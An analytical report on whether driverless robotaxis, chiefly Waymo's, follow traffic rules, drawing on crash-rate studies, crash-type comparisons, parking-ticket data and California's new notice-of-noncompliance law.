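Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport research centre Mcity, argues that Waymo has mostly driven on slower urban streets. IIHS partly corrected for this by excluding freeways, where 22% of the human crashes happened. But about a fifth of the remaining human crashes happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. Other differences may make Waymo's record look worse. Dense city areas generally have more crashes per mile, and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for humans.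 Waymo's own studies adjust for location but not for time of day, so neither they nor the IIHS analysis compares Waymo with human drivers under fully matching conditions.

Human ride-hail drivers are a closer match for robotaxis, since they do similar work. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the two in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark over about one million driverless miles, but Cruise's was well above it over about three-quarters of a million. The samples were small, but the contrast is a good reason not to apply Waymo's results to other companies.

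Both the IIHS study and Waymo's own rely on mileage that Waymo supplied. If Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study were really equal to that of human drivers, the company would have had to report 50 million miles after driving fewer than 16 million. Such an overstatement would be hard to sustain because California regulators also collect mileage from Waymo. Selective publication is a more serious concern, since a company with a poor crash rate has little reason to volunteer its mileage. An IIHS spokesperson told Zipper that there was not enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's services to draw conclusions.

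Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, objects to leaving out the remote staff who help the cars. She argues that a company can't show that its car is safe without describing "the nature of human babysitting". Waymo replied that the German firm TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme and found that it followed industry best practice. The crash rate still holds for the service as Waymo ran it, with people helping, but Cummings's objection matters to anyone who wants to credit the result to the software or predict what would happen if each remote worker looked after more cars.

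Cummings also warns, in Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars*, that driverless cars may replace human driving errors with "human coding errors". A bad software update can reach a whole fleet at once, and no one can foresee that from an average over several years. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" for safety data after major updates. Waymo says it tests every major update before release, and that dividing its mileage into smaller periods would make the statistics less certain. Both points are reasonable, so regulators need quick figures as well as precise ones. The IIHS study appeared 19 months after the last crash in its sample. The institute's president, David Harkey, says in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data system cannot continuously monitor a large expansion.

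### What a low crash rate implies about rule-following

A fleet that regularly ran red lights or failed to give way on busy streets would struggle to keep its crash rate two-thirds below that of human drivers, so Waymo's results are good evidence that its cars do not often break such rules in dangerous circumstances.

Lower crash rates do not show that robotaxis obey traffic rules more often than people do. Robotaxis don't drink or get tired, and they may brake sooner when another driver makes a mistake, so they could have fewer crashes even with the same number of violations. The IIHS rate also includes every crash, regardless of who struck whom or who contributed most.

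The crash rate is poor evidence of how often the cars break rules whose violation seldom leads to a collision. Suppose, using invented odds, that one in 100 red-light violations leads to a police-reportable crash, but only one in 100,000 illegal stops in a bike lane does. If running red lights had caused all 64 of Waymo's crashes, the cars would have run about 6,400 of them, or one every 7,800 miles. If illegal stops had caused all the crashes, there would have been about 6.4 million stops, or one every eight miles. With these odds, the crash count would rule out frequent red-light running but not frequent illegal stops.

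Streetsblog similarly objects that the IIHS study counts collisions but not cars that park in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. In December 2025, when Waymo was already reporting far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, it issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses.

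## What the pattern of crashes says about rule-breaking

A crash rate doesn't show who hit whom, and federal crash reports have no field for traffic violations. Researchers therefore look at the type of crash and which vehicle hit the other for clues to how the robotaxi was driving. They pick a type of crash that often results from breaking a particular rule and check whether robotaxis have more or fewer such crashes than human drivers.

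Crash types should be better evidence of whether drivers keep a safe following distance and give way than of whether they obey red lights. In *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions*, Zhang, Cai and Li (2023) studied 114,666 two-vehicle crashes in Michigan in which one driver was responsible. That driver had failed to stop within the clear distance ahead in 41% of the crashes, failed to give way in 28%, and disobeyed a sign or signal in only 5%.

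| Crash type | Rule the robotaxi may have broken | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It hits the car ahead | Keep a safe distance | The other car cut in and braked |
| It collides with an oncoming car during a left turn | Give way when turning | The oncoming driver ran a red light |
| It collides with a car on a crossing road | Obey the signal or stop sign | The other driver disobeyed it |
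| It hits a pole or kerb, with no other vehicle involved | Drive at a safe speed and stay in lane | It swerved to avoid someone who then left |

### A different mix of crashes

*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, published by Doyeon Jang in November 2026, compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. The comparison doesn't need mileage, so it can include companies that publish none. Jang reduced 3,773 federal filings to 2,450 separate incidents between 2021 and August 2026. The human data come from the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes. That sample currently ends in 2024, which left 828 incidents for the comparison.

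A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the narratives and assigned each crash a type from the federal list. Jang then had to exclude bumps too minor for a human driver to report. One set of definitions kept crashes with an injury, a deployed air bag or a tow. Another relied on the model's judgement of whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Jang accepted a difference between robotaxis and humans only if it held under every definition, and two did:

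- Crashes in which one vehicle turned across the other's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, had 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among driverless cars that they had among human drivers.
- Single-vehicle crashes had 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

A fleet can have a low share of single-vehicle crashes without having a low rate of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, ten of them single-vehicle. A robotaxi fleet also has ten single-vehicle crashes over that distance, but other drivers run into it so often that it has 200 crashes in total. Its single-vehicle share is half the human one, although its single-vehicle crash rate is the same. The mileage-based study by Teoh and colleagues rules this out for Waymo, whose single-vehicle crash rate was 85% below the human rate. Nobody can run the same check on companies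 that keep their mileage private.

The single-vehicle result is also easier to connect with the robotaxi's own driving, because there is usually no other driver to blame. The turning result combines crashes in which the robotaxi turned with crashes in which a human turned in front of it. Robotaxis might have few of these crashes because they obey the rule to give way, or for reasons unrelated to obeying it, such as braking quickly when someone else doesn't give way or driving routes with fewer difficult left turns.

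Mistakes by the language model could have distorted both results, since the crash types it assigned matched the reports' structured fields only 74% of the time. But the true share of single-vehicle crashes is probably even lower than the share the model found, because it caught all 59 that the fields could identify and wrongly added some others.

No field directly identifies turns across traffic, so Jang set an upper limit by counting every collision between motor vehicles in which either one was making a left turn or U-turn. Even with this upper limit, the robotaxi share was only 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share of turn-across-path crashes. But when Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which robotaxis drive, the upper limit rose above the human share, so the turning result depends more on trusting the model.

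An earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) seems to contradict it. They matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones and found automated vehicles less likely to crash in most situations, but 1.98 times as likely when turning and 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. As Jang points out, their sample mixes driverless cars with cars that have driver assistance and a human at the wheel. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, also combine the two. Tesla filed the most reports in their data, which end in July 2024, before its robotaxi service opened. Patterns in such combined data may describe human drivers using Tesla's software more than they describe robotaxis.

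### Who hits whom

In 2017 Favarò and colleagues examined California's early crash reports on test vehicles. In most of the crashes, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, usually when the test car was stopped or barely moving. That suggested careful driving, but the sample was only 26 crashes, according to Palit and colleagues, and human drivers also get hit from behind.

Jang adds a human baseline by using quasi-induced exposure, a method that estimates how much a group drives from the crash records themselves. For rear-end crashes it works like this:

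1. Take crashes between two vehicles. Each crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.
2. Assume that the struck vehicles are a random sample of traffic. If robotaxis make up 1% of traffic, they should be about 1% of the struck vehicles. The number of times other cars hit them can then stand in for their unpublished mileage.
3. Divide the robotaxis' share of striking vehicles by their share of struck vehicles:

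   *ratio = (robotaxis striking ÷ all striking) ÷ (robotaxis struck ÷ all struck)*

4. Each crash adds one vehicle to both totals, so the totals are equal and cancel out. What remains is the number of robotaxis striking divided by the number struck.
5. For all human drivers together, the same division gives exactly 1. A ratio below 1 means that a group hits others less often than its presence in traffic would predict.

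Driverless cars were the striking vehicle in about one serious crash for every eight in which they were struck, a ratio of 0.121. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.23, and other definitions of a serious crash gave ratios between 0.077 and 0.150. Without Waymo, which dominates the data, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45, so the evidence on other operators is weak.

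Teoh and colleagues found a similar pattern. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's driverless cars struck the other vehicle twice and were struck 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. Both studies use the same federal reports, so their agreement is more a check on the method than independent evidence.

Waymo's mileage also provides a test of the assumption in step 2. At human rates, its cars would have had about 22 crashes in each role. They hit other cars far less often, and other cars seem to have hit them less often too. The struck count therefore probably understates how much Waymo drove, which makes the figure of 0.15 less favorable to Waymo than the mileage-based 0.09. The evidence is weak, though, because the confidence interval for the struck rate just includes the human rate.

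The assumption can also fail in the opposite direction. If robotaxis brake abruptly, more drivers will run into them, and the ratio will fall even if the robotaxis hit other cars as often as before. A fleet that strikes four cars and is struck by 16 has a ratio of 0.25. If harsh braking doubles the 16 to 32, the ratio drops to 0.125, making the fleet look twice as good even though its driving has become worse.

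This has happened on real roads, as two closed federal investigations show:

- NHTSA (2024) analysed 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise cars, some of which may have been justified, and concluded that the cars had contributed to ten crashes. Four of them injured people.
- NHTSA (2025) found that Zoox cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox's recall report acknowledged that its software may have "braked unnecessarily hard".

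Both companies changed their software. For crashes before those changes, a low ratio could partly reflect bad braking.

Jang looked for such a bias by checking how often the robotaxi had stopped before the impact. Robotaxis had stopped in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human drivers, and Jang saw no sign of the bias. But a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when the car behind hits it, so this check would miss many such crashes.

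In other kinds of crash, robotaxis were stationary far more often than human-driven cars. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of robotaxis were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven cars. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. A stationary car can't be making a dangerous lane change, but it may have stopped where stopping was illegal, and we can't tell that from the crash type.

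The rear-end result also does not carry over to other rules. Zhang and colleagues found that the mix of drivers who were not responsible for a crash varied with what the other driver had done wrong. People over 60 made up 15% of them when the other driver had failed to stop in time, but 19% when the other driver had disobeyed a sign or signal. If the mix of struck vehicles differs between kinds of crash, the ratio of 0.121 for rear-end crashes cannot be used as an estimate for red lights.

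### Who contributed most

Teoh and colleagues also read the narratives of the 159 crashes that might have been reported to police, and judged that the automated car was, or may have been, the primary contributor in 23 of them, or 14%. If a two-car crash usually has one main contributor, average drivers should be the main contributor in about half of their two-car crashes.

Waymo's driverless cars caused 10 of their 64 crashes, or one for every 5 million miles. If human drivers cause half of their crashes, they cause about two per million miles, so Waymo's rate is roughly 90% lower. This estimate is rough because the researchers did not judge human crashes in the same way, but it is close to the reduction in liability claims, which insurers recorded separately.

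Contributor coding can identify behaviour that a count of striking vehicles misses. Among 53 front-to-rear crashes, the automated car was the striking vehicle in three but a possible primary contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, it may have been mainly responsible without being the striking vehicle. Quasi-induced exposure would treat a two-car crash of that kind only as evidence that the car was on the road.

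The coding also suggests where to look for violations. T-bone and angle crashes are the types most likely to result from ignoring a signal or failing to give way, and automated cars were possible primary contributors in 6 of the 45, as they were in 3 of the 5 crashes with cyclists. Cruise's cars were possible primary contributors in 20% of their crashes and Waymo's in 11%, but with ten such cases each, chance could explain the difference.

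The automated car was a definite or possible primary contributor in 77 of the 736 crashes. The main analysis left out 54 of those 77, which were too minor for a reasonable person to report, so a search for broken rules should include them too.

Zhang and colleagues warn that police citations, which a researcher could use to find out which rule a human driver broke, are a biased guide to responsibility. Officers are more likely to cite drivers with suspended licences or alcohol in their blood, even when those drivers did not cause the crash, and rarely cite drivers who died.

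### Traps in the federal data

Several features of the federal files can mislead analysts about how robotaxis drive, and Jang measured how much these features matter.

Companies describe driverless operation differently. In the field for driver type, Waymo enters "None", while Cruise entered a remote operator. Keeping only the "None" entries for 2021 to 2024 gives 456 incidents, 455 of them Waymo's. Adding the remote entries raises the total to 576 and lowers Waymo's share to 79%. An analyst who uses the narrower filter may not notice that the remaining data are almost all Waymo's and exclude Cruise, which had the more troubled record. However, the wider filter may include some cars that a remote human was steering.

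Tows are a poor sign of damage, because operators collect any robotaxi that can't resume driving itself. An analyst who treats every tow as a sign of a serious crash could therefore wrongly accuse robotaxis of reversing recklessly. In the full set of incidents, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Counting any tow makes reversing crashes appear 10.3 times as common among robotaxis as among human drivers, and same-direction sideswipes 2.2 times as common. Counting only tows of the other vehicle removes all the reversing crashes and cuts the sideswipe figure to 0.34.

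Driverless crashes look milder partly because some of the cars are empty. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This estimate is imperfect because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times.

Narratives also leave out facts that the same report records elsewhere. They failed to mention the injury in at least 7.5% of crashes that had one, the air bag in 18% of crashes where one deployed, and the police in 46% of crashes where the report named a police agency. These omissions need not be deliberate, since Cruise's failure to mention the dragging was not typical of routine filings. But they could be detected only because a separate field recorded the missing fact, and no field records a red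 light.

### Language models as readers

Researchers want to use language models to read the narratives because there are becoming too many crashes for people to keep up with. Teoh and colleagues call their own method of reading by hand unsustainable. Jang's model came fairly close to their results on whether a crash was serious enough to report to police. It output "yes" or "maybe" for 27% of a similar set of crashes, compared with their 22%.

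The model did much worse at identifying which vehicle struck the other. Although it was prompted to rely on the physical contact and ignore fault, it recognised only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact areas showed that the automated car did the striking. This lowered the automated car's share of striking roles from 10.7% to 4.1%. Jang attributes the errors to the model drifting towards the framing of the operators, who had written the narratives. The figure of 0.121 therefore uses the contact fields instead of the model's answers.

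Human readers at IIHS found that the robotaxi was the striking vehicle in 14% of crashes in their sample, which covered more serious crashes. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that people may be less influenced by the operator's framing than this model was. Irrelevant wording also affected the model. When Jang made edits that should not have changed its judgement about reporting a crash to police, the answer changed about 18% of the time. Renaming the operator was enough to change it in 14% of cases.

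Newer models may do better, but even a stronger model can't recover a fact missing from the narrative. Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, gave six leading models police narratives of fatal crashes in Arkansas and compared their answers with the official codes for 4,194 crashes. GPT-5.5 High did best of the six, but always choosing the most common code matched the official codes more often, and a simple set of keyword rules did about as well on measures that correct for how common each answer is.

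Agreement between the models and the official codes depended more on the question than on the model. It was high on whether a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, and low on lighting, road surface and work zones. The poor results on work zones suggest that models may be unreliable for finding robotaxis that ignored temporary closures. Some disagreements may not be the model's mistake, because the official codes can be wrong or rest on information outside the narrative. Still, a researcher should test a model separately on each fact needed to establish a violation, and compare its results with those of simple rule-based methods and human readers.

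### The Santa Monica collision

Even a well-documented crash may not show whether a robotaxi broke a rule. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A researcher classifying the crash by type would record that the robotaxi struck a pedestrian.

According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by federal crash investigators at the NTSB, the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. The girl got out of a car in a queue on the other side of the street and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV, away from any junction. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph before it braked and hit her. She reported minor injuries.

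The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The preliminary account does not give the car's speed as it left that zone. The car could have gone from 15 to 17 mph over 40 feet by accelerating gently, so the published facts don't show whether it obeyed the lower limit or slightly exceeded it.

Someone reading only the federal crash report would not know that there was any question about the car's driving. Waymo's narrative in NHTSA's *Report 30270-13850* (2026) describes a pedestrian emerging from behind an SUV and the car braking hard. It omits the school, the school zone and the approach speed. The speed field contains 6 mph, roughly the speed at impact. An analyst who mistook that for the approach speed would conclude that the car had been moving very slowly before it braked.

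Other records differ on basic points. Santa Monica police, quoted by WHMI (2026), called the crash a "non-injury collision" and said the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. NHTSA (2026) described the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB said it was in a queue at a stop sign.

Under the California rule reproduced by FindLaw (2026), a pedestrian outside a crosswalk must give way to vehicles close enough to be an immediate hazard, but the driver must still take due care. The girl's failure to give way would therefore not clear the robotaxi. A 2007 text of the state's speed law on the legal site Justia forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions, but treats a speed within the posted limit as lawful unless someone clearly proves otherwise. The robotaxi's speed of 17 mph in a 25 mph zone would therefore not conclusively show that its speed was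 lawful.

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that the company's peer-reviewed model predicted an impact at about 14 mph for a fully attentive human in the same situation. If the model is right, the car's quick braking probably spared her a worse injury. But the comparison appears to assume that the human would have approached at the same speed as the car. NHTSA opened its investigation to find out whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, which includes whether it should have been going more slowly before the girl appeared.

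## Parking tickets and police citations

A ticket is more direct evidence of a broken rule than a crash report, because it doesn't depend on a collision and is written by an officer rather than the operator. Robotaxis in California have received thousands of parking tickets, which an officer can leave on an empty car, but police could not cite them for moving violations until July 2026.

### San Francisco's parking tickets

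San Francisco's Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) ticketed Waymo's cars 589 times in 2024, with fines totaling about $65,000, according to The Washington Times (2025). City data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) show 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July. The weekly average rose from 11 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 145 in 2026.

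The 2024 total of 589 tickets may be too low. *Waymo's Robotaxis Racked Up $65,000 In Fines Just In San Francisco* (Dnistran, 2025) mentions 124 tickets for obstructing traffic as well as the 589 for parking. If the 589 doesn't already include those 124, the total for 2024 is 713, and the later rise is a little less steep.

Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) breaks down the 8,309 tickets from 2025 and 2026. About a quarter, 2,038, were for parking in stands, which are spaces reserved for buses and certain other vehicles. Others were for parking in prohibited zones, obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bike lanes.

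Three locations account for 15% of the tickets. Officers wrote 577 at 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at 150 Beach Street and 288 on a stretch of Drumm Street in the Financial District. Many cars may have repeated the same bad choice of stopping place at the North Point Street address. If Waymo removed that spot from its map, its total would fall by 7%, but its cars would be no better at choosing where to stop elsewhere. Officers may also have learned that they can reliably find illegally stopped Waymos there.

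### Tickets per car

Dividing the number of tickets by the number of cars gives a rough rate per car. heise online's *Waymo* puts the San Francisco fleet at about 300 cars in 2024. For the whole Bay Area, Gazetteer SF reports more than 800 cars in August 2025 and more than 1,200 in July 2026.

| Period | Tickets in San Francisco | Reported fleet | Area of fleet figure | Tickets per car per year |
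|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 300 | San Francisco | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 800 | Bay Area | 5.2 |
| 1 January to 19 July 2026 | 4,131 | 1,200 | Bay Area | 6.3 |

The last row covers 200 days, or 0.55 of a year, so the calculation is 4,131 ÷ (1,200 × 0.55) ≈ 6.3.

On these figures the rate tripled, but the fleet counts don't match the tickets well. The later counts include cars working in suburbs, where San Francisco's officers cannot ticket them. If only 900 of the 1,200 cars worked in the city, the 2026 rate would be 8.4. The fleet was also growing, so a count on one date may differ from the year's average. If Waymo averaged 200 cars in 2024 instead of 300, the rate for that year would be 2.9.

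These corrections could put the increase between about twofold and fourfold. They are unlikely to remove it, because the 2024 rate would equal 6.3 only if Waymo had averaged 94 cars that year.

Tickets per car can rise without a rise in violations per stop if each car makes more stops. Electrek describes the tickets as a byproduct of Waymo's growth. Growth in the fleet can't explain all of the increase, since the reported number of cars grew 2.7 times between 2024 and 2025 while tickets grew 7.1 times. But more stops per car might explain much of the rest. Waymo had a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024, so each car probably makes more pick-ups and drop-offs now.

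Rides would be a better measure of exposure, but the available figures cover all of California. Hubbard's data imply about 4.2 million Waymo rides in the state between April and June 2026, or 324,000 a week. If half of them were in San Francisco, the city's officers wrote about one ticket per 1,100 rides there. Each ride has at least two stops, so that is at most one ticket per 2,200 stops.

The share of stops that were illegal could be much higher, because officers miss most short illegal stops. Suppose an officer passes each stretch of kerb at random times, about once every two hours, and tickets every illegally stopped car. A one-minute drop-off then has about a one-in-120 chance of a ticket, and a 20-minute wait has a one-in-six chance. Waymo's cars would be making about 17,000 illegal stops a week if all 145 of their weekly tickets were for one-minute stops, but only 870 if all were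 for 20-minute waits. Waymo could narrow this range by publishing how long each car had been stopped when it was ticketed.

Changes in enforcement also make the trend harder to interpret. The SFMTA may have sent more officers to places where Waymos stop, or told officers to be stricter. Analysts could test for this by comparing Waymo's tickets with other vehicles' tickets at the same addresses. If both rose, stricter enforcement would be a likely cause.

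### Austin and the missing human benchmark

Waymo has far fewer tickets in Austin, Texas. City records obtained by The Wall Street Journal list 83 parking tickets since 2024, with fines totaling $9,325, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*. Sixty-four were for tow-away zones, 13 for unpaid meters and nine for double parking. These add up to 86, so some tickets may list more than one violation. The largest fine was $519, for stopping in a space reserved for disabled drivers in September 2024.

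The Austin records show 83 Waymo tickets over at least 22 months. At San Francisco's 2026 rate of 6.3 tickets per car per year, about seven cars would have collected that many. Waymo must have had more cars than that in Austin, since Teoh and colleagues counted 0.6 million driverless miles there by the end of 2024, so its ticket rate per car was much lower than in San Francisco.

Austin may have more legal places to stop, Waymo's cars may carry fewer riders there each day, or parking officers may pass less often, so we can't conclude that the cars follow the law better in Austin. Without the number of stops and some measure of enforcement, we can't tell which of these factors matters most.

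Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, argues that 64 tickets for the same kind of violation suggest a "system-level bug". Many cars running the same software could well repeat the same mistake. But a city has good reason to concentrate enforcement on tow-away zones, which would also produce many tickets of the same kind. Waymo might also have decided that brief stops there were acceptable, in which case the software was working as intended.

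The most useful comparison would be with taxis and ride-hail cars, which also stop often to pick up and drop off passengers, but there appears to be no published count of their parking tickets. heise online reports 1.2 million parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024. Waymo received 589 of them, or about one in 2,000. But the total includes tickets for cars that people left parked for hours, so it is a poor guide to how a human driver would do Waymo's job.

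A benchmark would be hard to build from parking tickets alone. Many ride-hail drivers use their own cars, and a number plate doesn't show whether the driver was working at the time. A city could match the plates and times on the tickets with the ride-hail companies' trip records, if the companies agreed to share them.

Even that comparison would favour human drivers, because robotaxis would probably get more tickets if both stopped illegally equally often. A driver waiting in a double-parked car can leave when an officer approaches, and the officer may ask the driver to move instead of writing a ticket. Popa points out that a robotaxi has no driver to ask.

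### Waymo's explanation

Waymo told The Washington Times that its cars get most of their tickets after dropping off a rider. A car may stop in a restricted zone if the only alternatives are a busy road or a place far from the rider's destination. The company said its cars always take the "safest option". It pays the tickets and says it works with the SFMTA's Fleet Program to reduce violations.

If that is right, many of the tickets went to cars that detected the restriction but stopped anyway because Waymo had judged the alternatives to be worse. This is plausible for a short stop in a bus stand beside heavy traffic, but less so for unpaid meters in Austin or street-cleaning zones in San Francisco, where the cars were more likely waiting between rides.

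The explanation also doesn't account for the hundreds of tickets at a few addresses. Once the first dozen tickets at an address had shown that stopping there was illegal, Waymo could have looked for a legal place nearby. Perhaps there was none within a reasonable walk, but the company would need to show that for each address.

Illegal stops can also make travel slower or less safe for other people. According to SFMTA data cited by The Washington Times, transit workers lost more than two hours of service time in 2024 because Waymo's cars parked illegally or collided with transit vehicles. That is a small total for a year, but the number of tickets has since grown many times over.

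Fines give Waymo little reason to change. Koopman told Electrek that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo." The average fine in 2025 and 2026 was $115, so at 6.3 tickets per car per year, fines cost the company about $2 per car per day. A ticket can change how the cars stop only if someone at the company acts on it. In November 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) described a Waymo driving around San Francisco with a parking ticket still on its windscreen.

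### Why police could not cite a driverless car

In California, a citation for a moving violation named a licensed driver and went on that driver's record. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* notes that this normally protects car owners from being punished for violations by people who borrow their cars. But it left police with nobody to cite when the driver's seat was empty.

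This became widely known after a traffic stop in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, early on 27 September 2025. Two officers were looking for drunk drivers and, according to *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), had been discussing how Waymos were starting to drive more like people. A Waymo facing them across the intersection then made a U-turn. The officers saw a sign forbidding the turn and put on their lights, and the car pulled over.

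When one officer reached the driver's window, it rolled down and a Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker and promised to look into what had happened. The officers reported the "glitch" to the company but wrote no citation, and the department said on Facebook that its citation books have no box for a robot.

The post drew more than 500 comments, according to Newsday (2025), many from people angry that the company had escaped a ticket. The illegal turn became public because the police found it amusing enough to post about. A researcher searching citation records would not find it, because the police issued no ticket.

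### How the notice of noncompliance works

California had already passed a law to close this gap. Assembly Bill 1777, enacted in 2024, created the notice of noncompliance, but the law could not take effect until the California DMV had written regulations. Under the resulting rules and the California DMV memo that explains them, the process works as follows:

1. An officer sees an alleged violation of the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance by a car with its ADS engaged. The officer may speak to the company's remote operator and say that a notice will follow.
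2. The officer writes down the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the car's number plate. The notice must also confirm that the ADS was engaged.
3. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company.
4. The company forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The deadline is 24 hours if the officer has requested a priority review because the driving appeared to put people at risk of injury.
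5. The DMV reviews the incident and decides whether the company needs to do anything about it.

The requirement in step 2 could be hard to meet. An empty driver's seat does not prove that the software was in control, because a remote human may have been driving. The officer may have to rely on the company's account, at least until the DMV examines the data.

The DMV can ask for evidence that police rarely have when they cite a human driver. According to the California State Assembly paper, this evidence includes speed, acceleration, braking and steering data, and video "recorded during the initiation of the stop". If that means only after the officer signals the car to pull over, the video could miss the violation.

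The notices that police can now give robotaxis carry no fine, though news reports often say police can "cite" or "ticket" the cars. A notice also adds no points to a licence, whereas a human driver who collects enough violations can lose theirs. Under the law as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. Researchers should therefore count notices as allegations and, if the DMV publishes the outcomes, separate the notices it confirmed from those it rejected.

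The Assembly paper says it is unclear what the DMV will do after receiving a notice. The Los Angeles Times article *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a partial answer from the department. Notices go to the manufacturer because it is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour. The DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit if it can't fix the problem or if violations continue.

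California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists restrictions on fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions. Such restrictions can cost a company far more than a fine. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. But the DMV has not said how many notices would lead to a restriction, or for which violations.

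California has adopted direct fines for robotaxis that block emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. Senate Bill 1246 sets these fines at up to $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). There is still no automatic fine when a robotaxi runs a red light in front of a police officer.

### No published count of notices

By early December 2026, five months after the process began, nobody appeared to have published a count of the notices police had issued or of the violations they alleged. The California DMV's new reporting rules cover the notices, so the department should be able to produce a count. Journalists obtained San Francisco's parking data from the city, and a similar request to the DMV might work.

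The Assembly paper gives 1 January 2026 as the date from which officers could issue the notices, but the DMV's memo gives 1 July. An analyst who used the earlier date would treat the six months before police had a working procedure as a period without violations.

A total alone would be of limited use. To compare it with human citations, researchers would need the section of law, the place and time of each alleged violation, and the DMV's decision. They would also need to know how many notices police wrote, not just how many companies forwarded to the DMV. The Assembly paper says it is unclear how an officer could check with the DMV that a company had submitted a notice. If police departments kept copies of their notices, an auditor could compare them with the ones companies submitted.

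### Citation law in other states

Arizona, Texas and Georgia addressed the lack of a human driver earlier. A 2018 order by Arizona's governor made the person or company operating a driverless car subject to traffic citations. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the automated driving system (ADS) its operator under traffic law, even when the owner was not in the car. Georgia's 2017 law expanded the definition of an operator to include anyone who causes a fully autonomous vehicle to travel with its ADS engaged.

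Police in these states could therefore legally cite a company, while California police could not. More moving citations in Phoenix than in San Francisco during 2025 would not have meant that the cars drove worse in Phoenix. Austin's 83 tickets are not useful for this comparison, because all the reported categories concern parking.

Citations in those states also differ from California's notices. An ordinary citation can lead to a fine and a court decision, whereas a notice goes to the DMV for review. Officers may write fewer notices if they think the notices will have no effect, or more if they expect the DMV to act.

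### What officers notice and write up

Police citations depend heavily on what a department chooses to enforce. The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Vision Zero Benchmarking* compares officer-issued citations in San Francisco and seven other cities from 2012 to 2022. In San Francisco, citations for running stop signs fell from nearly 1,500 per 100,000 residents in 2014 to just under 50 in 2022. Better driving is unlikely to explain all of this 30-fold drop. The office cautions that its figures partly reflect the priorities of traffic police and that some cities prefer to give warnings.

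This matters for the new notices because the expected number may be very small. San Francisco has about 800,000 residents, so its 2022 rate amounts to roughly 400 stop-sign citations a year. If robotaxis did 1% of the city's driving, ran stop signs as often as people do, and faced the same enforcement, police would write about four notices a year for this violation, or 1.7 in five months.

If robotaxis ran stop signs as often as human drivers, 1.7 stop-sign notices would be expected in five months, and the chance of seeing none would be nearly one in five. If they ran stop signs half as often, that chance would rise to 43%. Five months without a notice would therefore be only weak evidence that robotaxis obey stop signs better than people do.

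The choice of which violations to cite also affects comparisons between cities. In 2022, running red lights accounted for 11% of San Francisco's citations, but 5% to 7% in most of the other cities. Speeding accounted for about 30% in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but only 10% in Seattle. A robotaxi that often went slightly too fast would probably get a different mix of notices in each city, even if it drove the same way.

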